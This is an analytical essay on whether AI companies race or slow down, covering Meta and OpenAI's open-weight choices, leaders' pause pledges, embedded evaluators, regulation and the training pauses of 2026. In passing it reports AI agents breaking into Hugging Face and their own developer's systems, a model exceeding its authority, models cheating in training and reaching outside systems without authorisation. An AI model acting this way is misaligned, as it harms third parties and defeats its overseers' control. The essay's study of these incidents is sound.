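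Meta also seems to have been interested in a closed model before the safety finding. In July 2025, CNBC reported that leaders of Meta's new AI laboratory favoured a closed model, though a spokesperson said the company's position had not changed. That December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) described plans for a model that customers would pay to use. Wang's remark does not establish whether Meta had found the biological risk by then. But the laboratory's leaders had barely started work in July, so they probably had other reasons for favouring a closed model.

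One explanation for Meta's switch from open to closed models is revenue. Another, which The Next Web (2026) considers more candid, is that Meta was trying to catch up and may not have wanted rivals to copy its methods. This is plausible, but being behind also explains why Meta would give models away, so it can't explain why Meta switched.

The new need for revenue explains the switch better, although Meta was in no hurry to earn much from each customer. Similar models from rivals cost $25 to $50 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, and Meta priced Muse Spark 1.1, the next version, far below that. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidise such prices with its advertising income. So Meta had found that it could undercut its rivals without publishing weights. The safety reason was real, but Meta would probably have withheld Muse Spark's weights even without it.

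### Why did Meta start publishing again?

Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. The model was easy to give away because it is small enough to run on a computer with a single graphics card, and because Meta kept its larger models for sale.

The release of Muse Spark Open on 15 October is harder to reconcile with Wang's explanation. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it is a large model that two high-end desktop computers can run. Meta gave it extra safety training and found that it met the company's thresholds for release. Six months earlier, Meta had relied on detection and monitoring to make Muse Spark safe enough, but it can do neither for a downloaded copy. Training can make a model refuse more reliably, but users can undo this with further training. Meta may have found a way to remove the dangerous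 knowledge itself, or decided that one more open model mattered less now that other open models were so capable. It published detailed results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report later.

Competition and demand offer a simpler explanation. Nolan (2026) reports that Zuckerberg presented open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models were approaching the American frontier. The leading American developers kept their best models closed, so Meta could hope to become the main American supplier of open ones. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* adds that businesses worried about the rising cost of running AI and wanted more control over their models. Meta may also have gained a regulatory advantage. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*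 (2026) cites two sources who said the Trump administration would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published with Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". A company that believed this would be unlikely to give away a model that put it two months ahead. Meta could publish Muse Spark Open without giving up a lead because it was not ahead of the best closed models.

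Meta's position in the race explains its openness in 2023–24 and again in 2026 well, but revenue better explains the closed period between them. Safety concerns probably affected which models Meta opened and when. Competition can't have dictated either policy, as the strong thesis would require, because Meta faced fierce competition throughout and gave competitive reasons for both opening and closing its models.

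### R1 and OpenAI's open model

DeepSeek claimed that R1 matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. A week after its release, Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

Altman's remark is good evidence that OpenAI felt pressure. Chief executives rarely admit so openly that a rival has made them hurry, and he was speaking on the record, at the time, about a named competitor. But it is hard to find a release that he brought forward, so the remark is only weak evidence that any particular model came out early. OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, 11 days after R1, but Altman had already said on 17 January that it would arrive in about a couple of weeks. He also had a reason to promise speed, because investors were suddenly questioning how much American companies spent on AI.

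R1's effect on OpenAI's policy is easier to see. OpenAI had not published the weights of a new language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On the day it launched o3-mini, Altman told Reddit users that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though not all his colleagues agreed and changing course was not the top priority. Two months later, he announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model. Llama had been freely available for almost two years without prompting such a change, so R1 is the most likely trigger.

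OpenAI then postponed the model twice. In June 2025, Altman said that his researchers had done something unexpected and needed more time, which sounds like an attempt to improve the product. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again for further safety tests, noting that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were released. The same day, Moonshot published Kimi K2, a powerful open-weight model. A sceptic might suspect that OpenAI wanted to improve its model before anyone compared it with Kimi K2, but the company also had a specific safety question to answer.

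*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous its open-weight model could become in the wrong hands. The researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cyberattacks, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and let the model practise them by trial and error with a web browser. For cyberattacks, they trained it to write and run code in contests to break into prepared systems.

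Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model had not reached High. OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models on 5 August.

OpenAI's fine-tuning tests were far more relevant than ordinary tests, because OpenAI has better training methods than most attackers. They could not cover techniques that had yet to be invented, which people can apply to the published weights for years. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* had reported complaints that OpenAI was neglecting this kind of test. Four months later, OpenAI had done one thoroughly, so the company could find the time when it thought the matter important enough.

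OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would give attackers much they didn't already have. Wallace and colleagues found that it might slightly raise the biological abilities of open models, but some other open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. This comparison is a sensible measure of added risk, but if every developer relied on it, each could publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last without any of them being responsible for a large increase. OpenAI's better defence was that gpt-oss also stayed below a threshold that did not depend on other companies' models.

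Competition thus probably influenced OpenAI's decision to publish weights, while concern about safety delayed publication by about three weeks. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, because it had little to earn directly from a free model, the model was weaker than o3, and GPT-5 launched two days after the release. Even so, OpenAI had some real choice about speed, since it waited while Kimi K2 attracted the developers it wanted.

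### What can a closed developer gain by waiting?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. This lag limits how long a closed developer can keep a dangerous ability from the public.

Suppose a company finishes such a model on 1 January and open-weight developers match it on 1 May. Holding the model until April would prevent three months of misuse. But from May, anyone could download a similar model without safeguards, so waiting until July would lose the company more sales and prevent little more misuse.

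This calculation assumes that the open developers progress on their own. Many also learn from closed models through *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. Meta defends the practice, calling learning from other models an important principle of open development. If the open developers in the example needed the closed model's answers, delaying its launch from January to April could push their release back as far as August. Waiting would then protect the public for longer than the four-month gap implies.

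The gap also depends on what is measured. A Moonshot model came close to GPT-6 Astra on one index about two months after Astra's launch, while GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos at exploiting software flaws six months after Anthropic announced Mythos. An average over many abilities may therefore be a poor guide to the gap in dangerous ones.

Delaying a release by even a few months can be useful. Anthropic used the delay of Mythos to help companies repair their software before attackers had an equally good tool. Some faults are also worth fixing regardless of what rivals release. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in tests, and the existence of an equally capable open model would not have made Astra safer for OpenAI's customers.

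### Is publishing weights itself a safety measure?

Supporters of open release argue that it makes the world safer. Mark Zuckerberg makes the case in full in an essay. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that it appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superhuman hacking tool, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair the flaws. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because nobody could then check what those companies or their AI did.

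Hugging Face's experience gives this argument some practical support. The Straits Times reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the company in July 2026, it defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because the safeguards on closed models restricted cybersecurity work. Open weights also let people keep private data on their own machines and let researchers study a model without its developer's permission.

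The argument is weaker where attackers gain more than defenders from the same tool, which can happen if a flaw takes longer to fix than to exploit. Developers can also help defenders without publishing weights, as Anthropic did with Mythos, although a small company like Hugging Face may struggle to get early access in time. Meta itself implicitly concedes that giving everyone the same tool at the same time is not always safest, since it proposes giving the government early versions of new models to secure critical systems first.

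Biology is a harder case, because no software update can protect people from a new disease. Zuckerberg replies that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge. Both points are reasonable, but past attackers did not have expert help from an AI model. He adds that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could tighten the safeguards on a closed model or shut it down, but it cannot do either to the copies of Muse Spark Open that people have already downloaded.

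## Do company leaders act on their stated wish to slow down together?

The heads of several frontier developers say they would slow down if the others did. Continuing to race is consistent with that statement, because the others have not slowed down. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would release its model even if it were willing to sign a binding agreement for all developers to hold back releases, so its launches can't show that its leader is insincere.

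His words can't show that he is sincere either, since he risks little by asking for a deal that nobody expects. If a joint slowdown would cost a company $10 billion, and calling for one earns it $100 million in goodwill, the company gains as long as its call raises the chance of a deal by less than one percentage point. A call for a slowdown is therefore better evidence of sincerity when a deal is within reach than when it looks hopeless.

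Some actions are harder to fake than statements. A leader who wants a joint slowdown should support binding rules, let outsiders verify what his company does, and propose terms that would restrict his own company as well as its rivals. He might also accept some disadvantage by slowing down before anyone else, although this is the least fair test, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma loses by going first even if its leader sincerely wants a deal. Opposition to binding rules is harder to excuse, because a law that covers every developer would create the condition the leader claims to be waiting for, though he may have good reasons to dislike a particular bill.

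### The promises and their conditions

| Date | Who | What they would do | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI, in its Charter | Stop competing with another project and start helping it | The project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to human-level AI first |
| February 2023 | Altman | Limit the growth of computing power used for new models | The most advanced developers agree to it "at some point" |
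| March 2023 | Musk, as a signatory of the pause letter | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | All key developers take part, and outsiders can verify it |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Support a pause | Every other company and country pauses too |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Work out a slower pace with Hassabis | The United States stops selling advanced chips to China |
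| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | Take in embedded evaluators | None |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | Slow the growth of capabilities | Companies in democracies coordinate, and the delay does not exceed their lead over China |
| 12 September 2026 | Altman | Take in embedded evaluators | None |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve its successors | A law binds every frontier developer |
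| 30 November 2026 | Altman and Brockman | Stop at successive capability thresholds until safeguards are adequate | Developers share common standards |

OpenAI's Charter contains the most generous of these promises, because the other project would not have to slow down in return. The Charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. OpenAI has never invoked the promise. To do so, it would have to admit that it was behind, and it alone would judge whether the rival was close enough and careful enough.

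The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) points out that Altman wrote two blog posts in February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, on why people should fear and regulate superhuman AI. He had no AI business to protect at the time, so these posts are better evidence of his beliefs than his later writing.

Musk's signature is weaker evidence, because someone starting an AI company had a lot to gain from a six-month pause by the leading developers. He registered xAI in March 2023, the month the pause letter appeared, and announced it that July. This did not break the letter's terms, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in any case no developer paused.

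Amodei did not support the 2023 pause. In his September essay, he explains that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that today's models offer almost endless material for alignment research.

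By this account, Amodei would have declined a joint slowdown in 2023 even if every rival had agreed, so race pressure does not explain why Anthropic kept going that year. The account is slightly at odds with Anthropic's claim that it held Claude back in 2022 partly to do more safety work. It also leaves out other uses for a slowdown, such as writing laws and securing model weights.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Amodei also said he would like more time, but thought geopolitical rivals made an enforceable agreement very hard. He was confident that he and Hassabis could reach an agreement if China were not in the race. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei argued in an essay that same month that slowing down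 was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on.

Employees acted before company leaders did, when staff at frontier developers circulated an open letter in July 2026 called "Pacing the Frontier", the phrase Amodei later used for his essays. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by someone who regretted missing the chance to sign, raises the concern that market competition and the need to pay off debts were driving the two leading companies. Of these, only competition is race pressure, and a joint slowdown would make the debts harder to repay.

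### Nine hours in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. China had not become any easier to bargain with since January, so the change came from his estimate of the danger.

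He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
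2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step but made no such commitment to slow down, which would require its largest sacrifice.

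According to Berkowitz, Musk posted "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, though he had kept out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to pace frontier development. He also promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI, which was the only commitment in the three leaders' replies that anyone could later check. At 7 p.m., Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

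A deal looked more plausible than it had in 2023, which makes these statements somewhat more informative. But the companies also had a new reason to make them. American elections were 51 days away, and legislators wanted to act. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

Zuckerberg dissented three days later, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He has argued that it is more dangerous for a few companies to keep powerful AI to themselves. Since he would rather see every company release its models than every company hold them back, Meta's position looks more like deadlock than a prisoner's dilemma, and fear of rivals need not explain why it continues. His view may be sincere. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz traces much of the disagreement about pacing to different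 expectations of how fast AI will advance without intervention.

On 16 September, TechRadar's opinion column *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* criticized the companies for not naming any upcoming model they would delay as a result. The criticism was fair at the time, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra 12 days later.

### Have they let the evaluators in?

The evaluator pledges allow the clearest comparison between what company leaders say and what they do, because Amodei and Altman made nearly the same promise on the same day and neither made it conditional on a rival's actions.

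Anthropic and OpenAI both hesitated over the details of outside review. They had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The difficulty is real, since the facts that show whether a model is dangerous may also help a competitor copy it. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them, and on 15 October it announced that METR's staff had begun working inside the company. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

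| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six METR employees with laptops and office space | Four organisations, including six people from Apollo for four months and a six-week project by Transluce |
| What they examine | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed topics, such as whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | OpenAI approves the employees in advance, and assessors cannot read the internal messaging system |
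| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can remove narrowly defined information | OpenAI can remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise for one evaluator. METR can see roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams can see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* confirms that METR can also publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, for instance, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

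OpenAI's arrangements are useful but fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is a central purpose of embedding evaluators. Apollo also cannot publish something important that an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

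Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees matter because they reveal an evaluator's blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The reply is reasonable for a first attempt, but Anthropic had set a standard a month earlier, and METR works with both companies.

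Three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired also accused the company of retreating from Altman's pledge. They have an obvious grievance, but they knew the subject well. One had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Another recalled asking colleagues why they were still bargaining with auditors over small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly promised it, and said nobody had a good answer.

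Competition is a poor excuse for the shortfall, because OpenAI's closest rival had already accepted the greater exposure. OpenAI may have had more to hide or fear. California sued OpenAI the week the company announced the assessors, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company facing such a lawsuit has legal reasons to limit what outsiders can publish.

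### The White House accord

OpenAI presented its assessors as support for a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it had signed with President Trump on 29 September alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for oversight, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

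OpenAI tied its evaluator programme to the accord. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September, but he thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord. If so, the accord may have made it easier for OpenAI to do less than Altman had promised, since it could point to a standard that all its main rivals had accepted. The accord probably raised the standard for Google, Meta and xAI, which had made no comparable promise.

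All six signed on the same day, so the accord is weak evidence of which leader wanted it most. Signing had few downsides for them, unlike refusing the president in public. Amodei welcomed the accord but considers voluntary promises insufficient, because one company breaking its word could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

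### Which laws have they supported?

The most demanding early bill was California's SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for amendments, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it said it was not certain. Musk supported the bill, even though it would have covered his company xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

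OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Many people who want strict regulation agree, since one national law is easier to follow than fifty state laws. The argument is more persuasive when the company making it then works to get a national law passed.

In June 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, a form of *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. Amodei opposed the ban as "too blunt" and asked for a national law requiring developers to publish how they test their models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies, but that companies might lose the incentive as models grew more powerful. The request was modest, since the law would mostly have required what his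 company was already doing.

California passed a transparency law of this kind, SB 53, that September. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed. OpenAI did not, and had asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. In June 2026, Amodei went further and said that the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This was before the Hugging Face attack made binding limits popular.

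OpenAI also changed its position in September 2026, when it called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). The call fits its earlier preference for federal law, but it came after OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company and the Senate had begun to take an interest.

Political donations show a similar split. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a founding donor to Leading the Future, a group that spends on elections and opposes strict state AI laws. Meta set up its own election groups. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* doubts that such groups have much power, because there is little evidence that the cryptocurrency industry's similar group decided elections. But the donors presumably expected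 some effect, so their spending still indicates what they want.

Brockman donated to Leading the Future as a private citizen, and a person can consistently support strict national standards and oppose state ones. But when the group began work in 2025, the United States had no national standards for frontier AI, so weakening state standards would have left very little regulation.

### Two proposals on the same day

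On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published terms for a slower race. Amodei's are closer to a draft law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), they would apply to any company whose models are at or near the frontier:

- Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and they disclose serious incidents.
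- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the authorities can block those that pose unacceptable risks.
- Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators.
- Developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency can extend the period.
- The authorities can block the training or use of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

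Several of these terms would hurt Anthropic. It uses its own models heavily in research, so a waiting period would reduce an advantage that METR found to be large. The national rules would also be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and a company that obeyed them could still be liable for harm caused by its negligence, as passages quoted by Mowshowitz show. A company that only wanted predictable rules would have asked for the opposite on both points.

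Altman and Brockman propose limiting how intelligent AI can be relative to people, and raising that limit only as confidence in safety and human abilities grow. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was not a natural position for him to be excited about.

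To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. If a model gives the i-th piece of a text the probability pᵢ, its perplexity over N pieces is:

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct next piece of text a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and the results are hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text and divides it up in the same way. But a developer can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss some of the most dangerous progress.

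OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also suggests that the first threshold should depend on how easily people can monitor a model. Such a threshold could bind OpenAI itself, which found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company has also published its models' perplexity over time, although the figures could help competitors. However, Altman and Brockman do not say who would set the limits or what would happen to a developer that ignored them. They leave the final question of how far AI should surpass people to "society" and give the government no role.

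Neither proposal is a pause, but AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts rules that require safety before a specific development as a form of slowing down, because they imply slower progress. That seems right, as long as the requirements are strict enough to delay something.

Lifland doubts that Amodei's are. His group's model projects that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies can use for AI research.

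Anthropic's voluntary version of the waiting period lasts 14 days. Lifland calls it non-negligible and projects delays of about two weeks and four weeks if the company kept it up throughout the most rapid phase of progress. Amodei is prepared to wait 14 days alone but proposes 60 to 90 days if everyone must wait. The voluntary period is about a fifth as long, which gives a rough idea of how much competition reduces caution. He could presumably wait longer alone, but if the strong thesis were correct, he should not be able to wait even 14 days.

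Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want more than a slowdown and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

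### How the leaders compare

| Leader | Supports binding rules | Accepts outside verification | Proposes terms that would bind his company | Accepted a cost before rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Yes, and increasingly strict ones | Yes, with METR inside the company | Yes, in detail | Yes, by delaying training |
| Altman | Sometimes: opposed SB 1047, later called for national rules | Partly, and less than he promised | Yes, but names no enforcer | Yes, by pausing training after his company's own incidents |
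| Hassabis | Unclear: endorsed Amodei's direction, but Google opposed SB 1047 | Through the accord | No detailed terms | None known |
| Musk | Supported SB 1047 | Through the accord | No detailed terms | None known |
| Zuckerberg | Generally not: Meta opposed SB 1047 | Through the accord | No | A delayed model, which he cited as a reason not to slow down jointly |

Amodei has acted most consistently with his words, but he also had the most to gain from looking careful, because Anthropic markets itself on safety. Altman's record suggests he would accept a joint slowdown but backs down on verification when it becomes uncomfortable. Musk and Hassabis have mostly expressed agreement. Hassabis chairs Google DeepMind and is Alphabet's chief scientist, so he may lack the power to commit Google on his own.

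### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks reads the same record very differently. He accuses the companies of seeking an exemption from antitrust law in order to "form a cartel", in a post quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The economic argument behind the charge runs roughly as follows:

1. Audits and evaluators cost about the same whether a company is large or small.
2. Large companies can therefore afford them more easily.
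3. A large company that already pays for them gains if the law forces its rivals to pay too.
4. **Conclusion:** its support for such a law is no evidence that it cares about safety.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this raising rivals' costs, and points out that Anthropic adopted evaluators and then asked governments to impose them on everyone else. Townhall's columnist adds that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. Liability grows with the harm a company's products do, so it would burden Anthropic more than a start-up.

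A leader's request for an audit law that covers rivals doesn't show whether the leader is sincere, because a cynical leader would want the same law. Other parts of Amodei's position can distinguish the two. In November, he defended liability and the right of states to go further, neither of which protects a large company. His rules would also apply only at or near the frontier, so they would spare most start-ups, although they might burden a company trying to catch up or to publish open weights.

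Amodei's support for export controls is more convenient for Anthropic, since they would hold back Chinese competitors with little downside for the company. He wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). His support also follows from his argument, because a longer lead over China would give American companies more time to be careful.

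The evaluators' independence is another weak point. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which worries experts CNA cites. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR has received money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Even if METR's judgement is sound, evaluators assigned by a public agency would deserve more trust than those the companies choose themselves.

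Sacks also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, people would know they were after regulatory capture. Both have since delayed or paused some training, which weakens the charge by his standard unless the delays were too small to count. Seeking regulatory capture also does not rule out sincerity, because a chief executive may want a law for the public's sake and be glad that it inconveniences his competitors.

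### Would an agreement be legal?

If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI privately agreed to train their next models more slowly, they might break American antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Customers who won a lawsuit could collect three times their losses. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research but only partly covers an agreement to slow down. Directors might also have to explain to shareholders why they gave up revenue.

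In June, before Amodei's September essay, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it. Amodei has since asked for a narrow waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies have questioned whether this would strengthen the largest companies. A leader who sincerely wants to slow down therefore risks a lawsuit by making a private agreement, or an accusation of forming a cartel by asking for permission.

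The federal government could remove the problem by imposing the limits itself, but Trump has shown little interest in doing so. InfoCom reports that he has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules and warned that strict ones could slow American progress.

Antitrust law is only a partial excuse for inaction. A company can still slow down alone, admit evaluators or publish its safety rules, and American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law. Amodei has promised to make such lobbying a priority as chief executive, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. The other leaders could join him now or publish their own bill without an antitrust waiver.

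## What happened when developers paused training in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down alone in 2026, without waiting for a law or an antitrust waiver. A pause in training is a stricter test of restraint than a delayed launch, because a developer that withholds a finished model can still use it to build the next one. The pauses varied widely in what they stopped and for how long:

| When | Developer | What stopped | How long | What prompted it |
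|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | Faulty tasks and cheating in training |
| From 20 July | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks | A break-in by its own agents |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Unclear | The break-in, and signs that Astra was very good at hacking |
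| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Unauthorised access to outside systems during tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days at most | An agent that reached the internet |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

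### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research systems. OpenAI shut down the service that runs code during training, restored a more restricted version, and reviewed its projects one at a time to decide which could safely restart. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Some experiments with Astra-class models continued, but most of the computing power they used went to testing the new security measures.

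Some of this was repair work, which a company with an intruder in its machines has to do whatever its rivals are doing. OpenAI's handling of its largest planned reinforcement learning run is better evidence of restraint. It kept that run on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI reported that it restarted the run on 28 August, 39 days after the July discovery, while still holding back some smaller experiments. But it did not say when the run would otherwise have started, so the real delay may have been much shorter.

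OpenAI also changed how it supervises training. If its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert and staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but did not quantify either.

On 7 August, OpenAI let researchers run Astra only in more secure environments, once it suspected that the model might have Critical cyberattack capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

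OpenAI later published figures on what its researchers did with the computing power. In the week after the restriction, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If Astra-class work had been using A processors and other models B, then:

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

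B was therefore about 2.9 times A. Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%.

So the August restriction slowed work on Astra but hardly reduced the amount of training, whereas the July shutdown caused a sharp fall. OpenAI concluded that when a company restricts one use of its computing power, it will naturally shift that power to other uses. A pause on a single model therefore sets a developer back less than it appears to, and also does less to slow AI progress. The figures cover one week and only the work that OpenAI chose to analyse. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent them, because they make its restraint look smaller.

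### Anthropic's pauses before and after its incidents

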